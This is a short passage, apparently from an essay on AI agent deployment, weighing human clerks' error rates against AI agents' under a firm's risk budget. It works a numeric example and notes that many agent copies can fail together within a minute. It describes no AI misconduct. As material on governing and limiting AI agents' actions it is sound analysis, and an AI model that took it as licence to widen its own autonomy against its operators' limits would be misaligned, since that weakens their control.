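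The hardest version of the objection to answer is that people make mistakes too. Suppose the firm's clerks cause serious harm once in 200,000 actions. If they take over the 190,000 actions that the budget doesn't allow the agents to take, the yearly chance of serious harm is about 60%, compared with about 18% if the agents do everything. The firm should then set one risk tolerance for the work, whoever does it, and compare the agents with the people who would replace them. That comparison must include the size of the losses, because a thousand copies of an agent can all make the same mistake within a minute, while a clerk usually makes one at a time.
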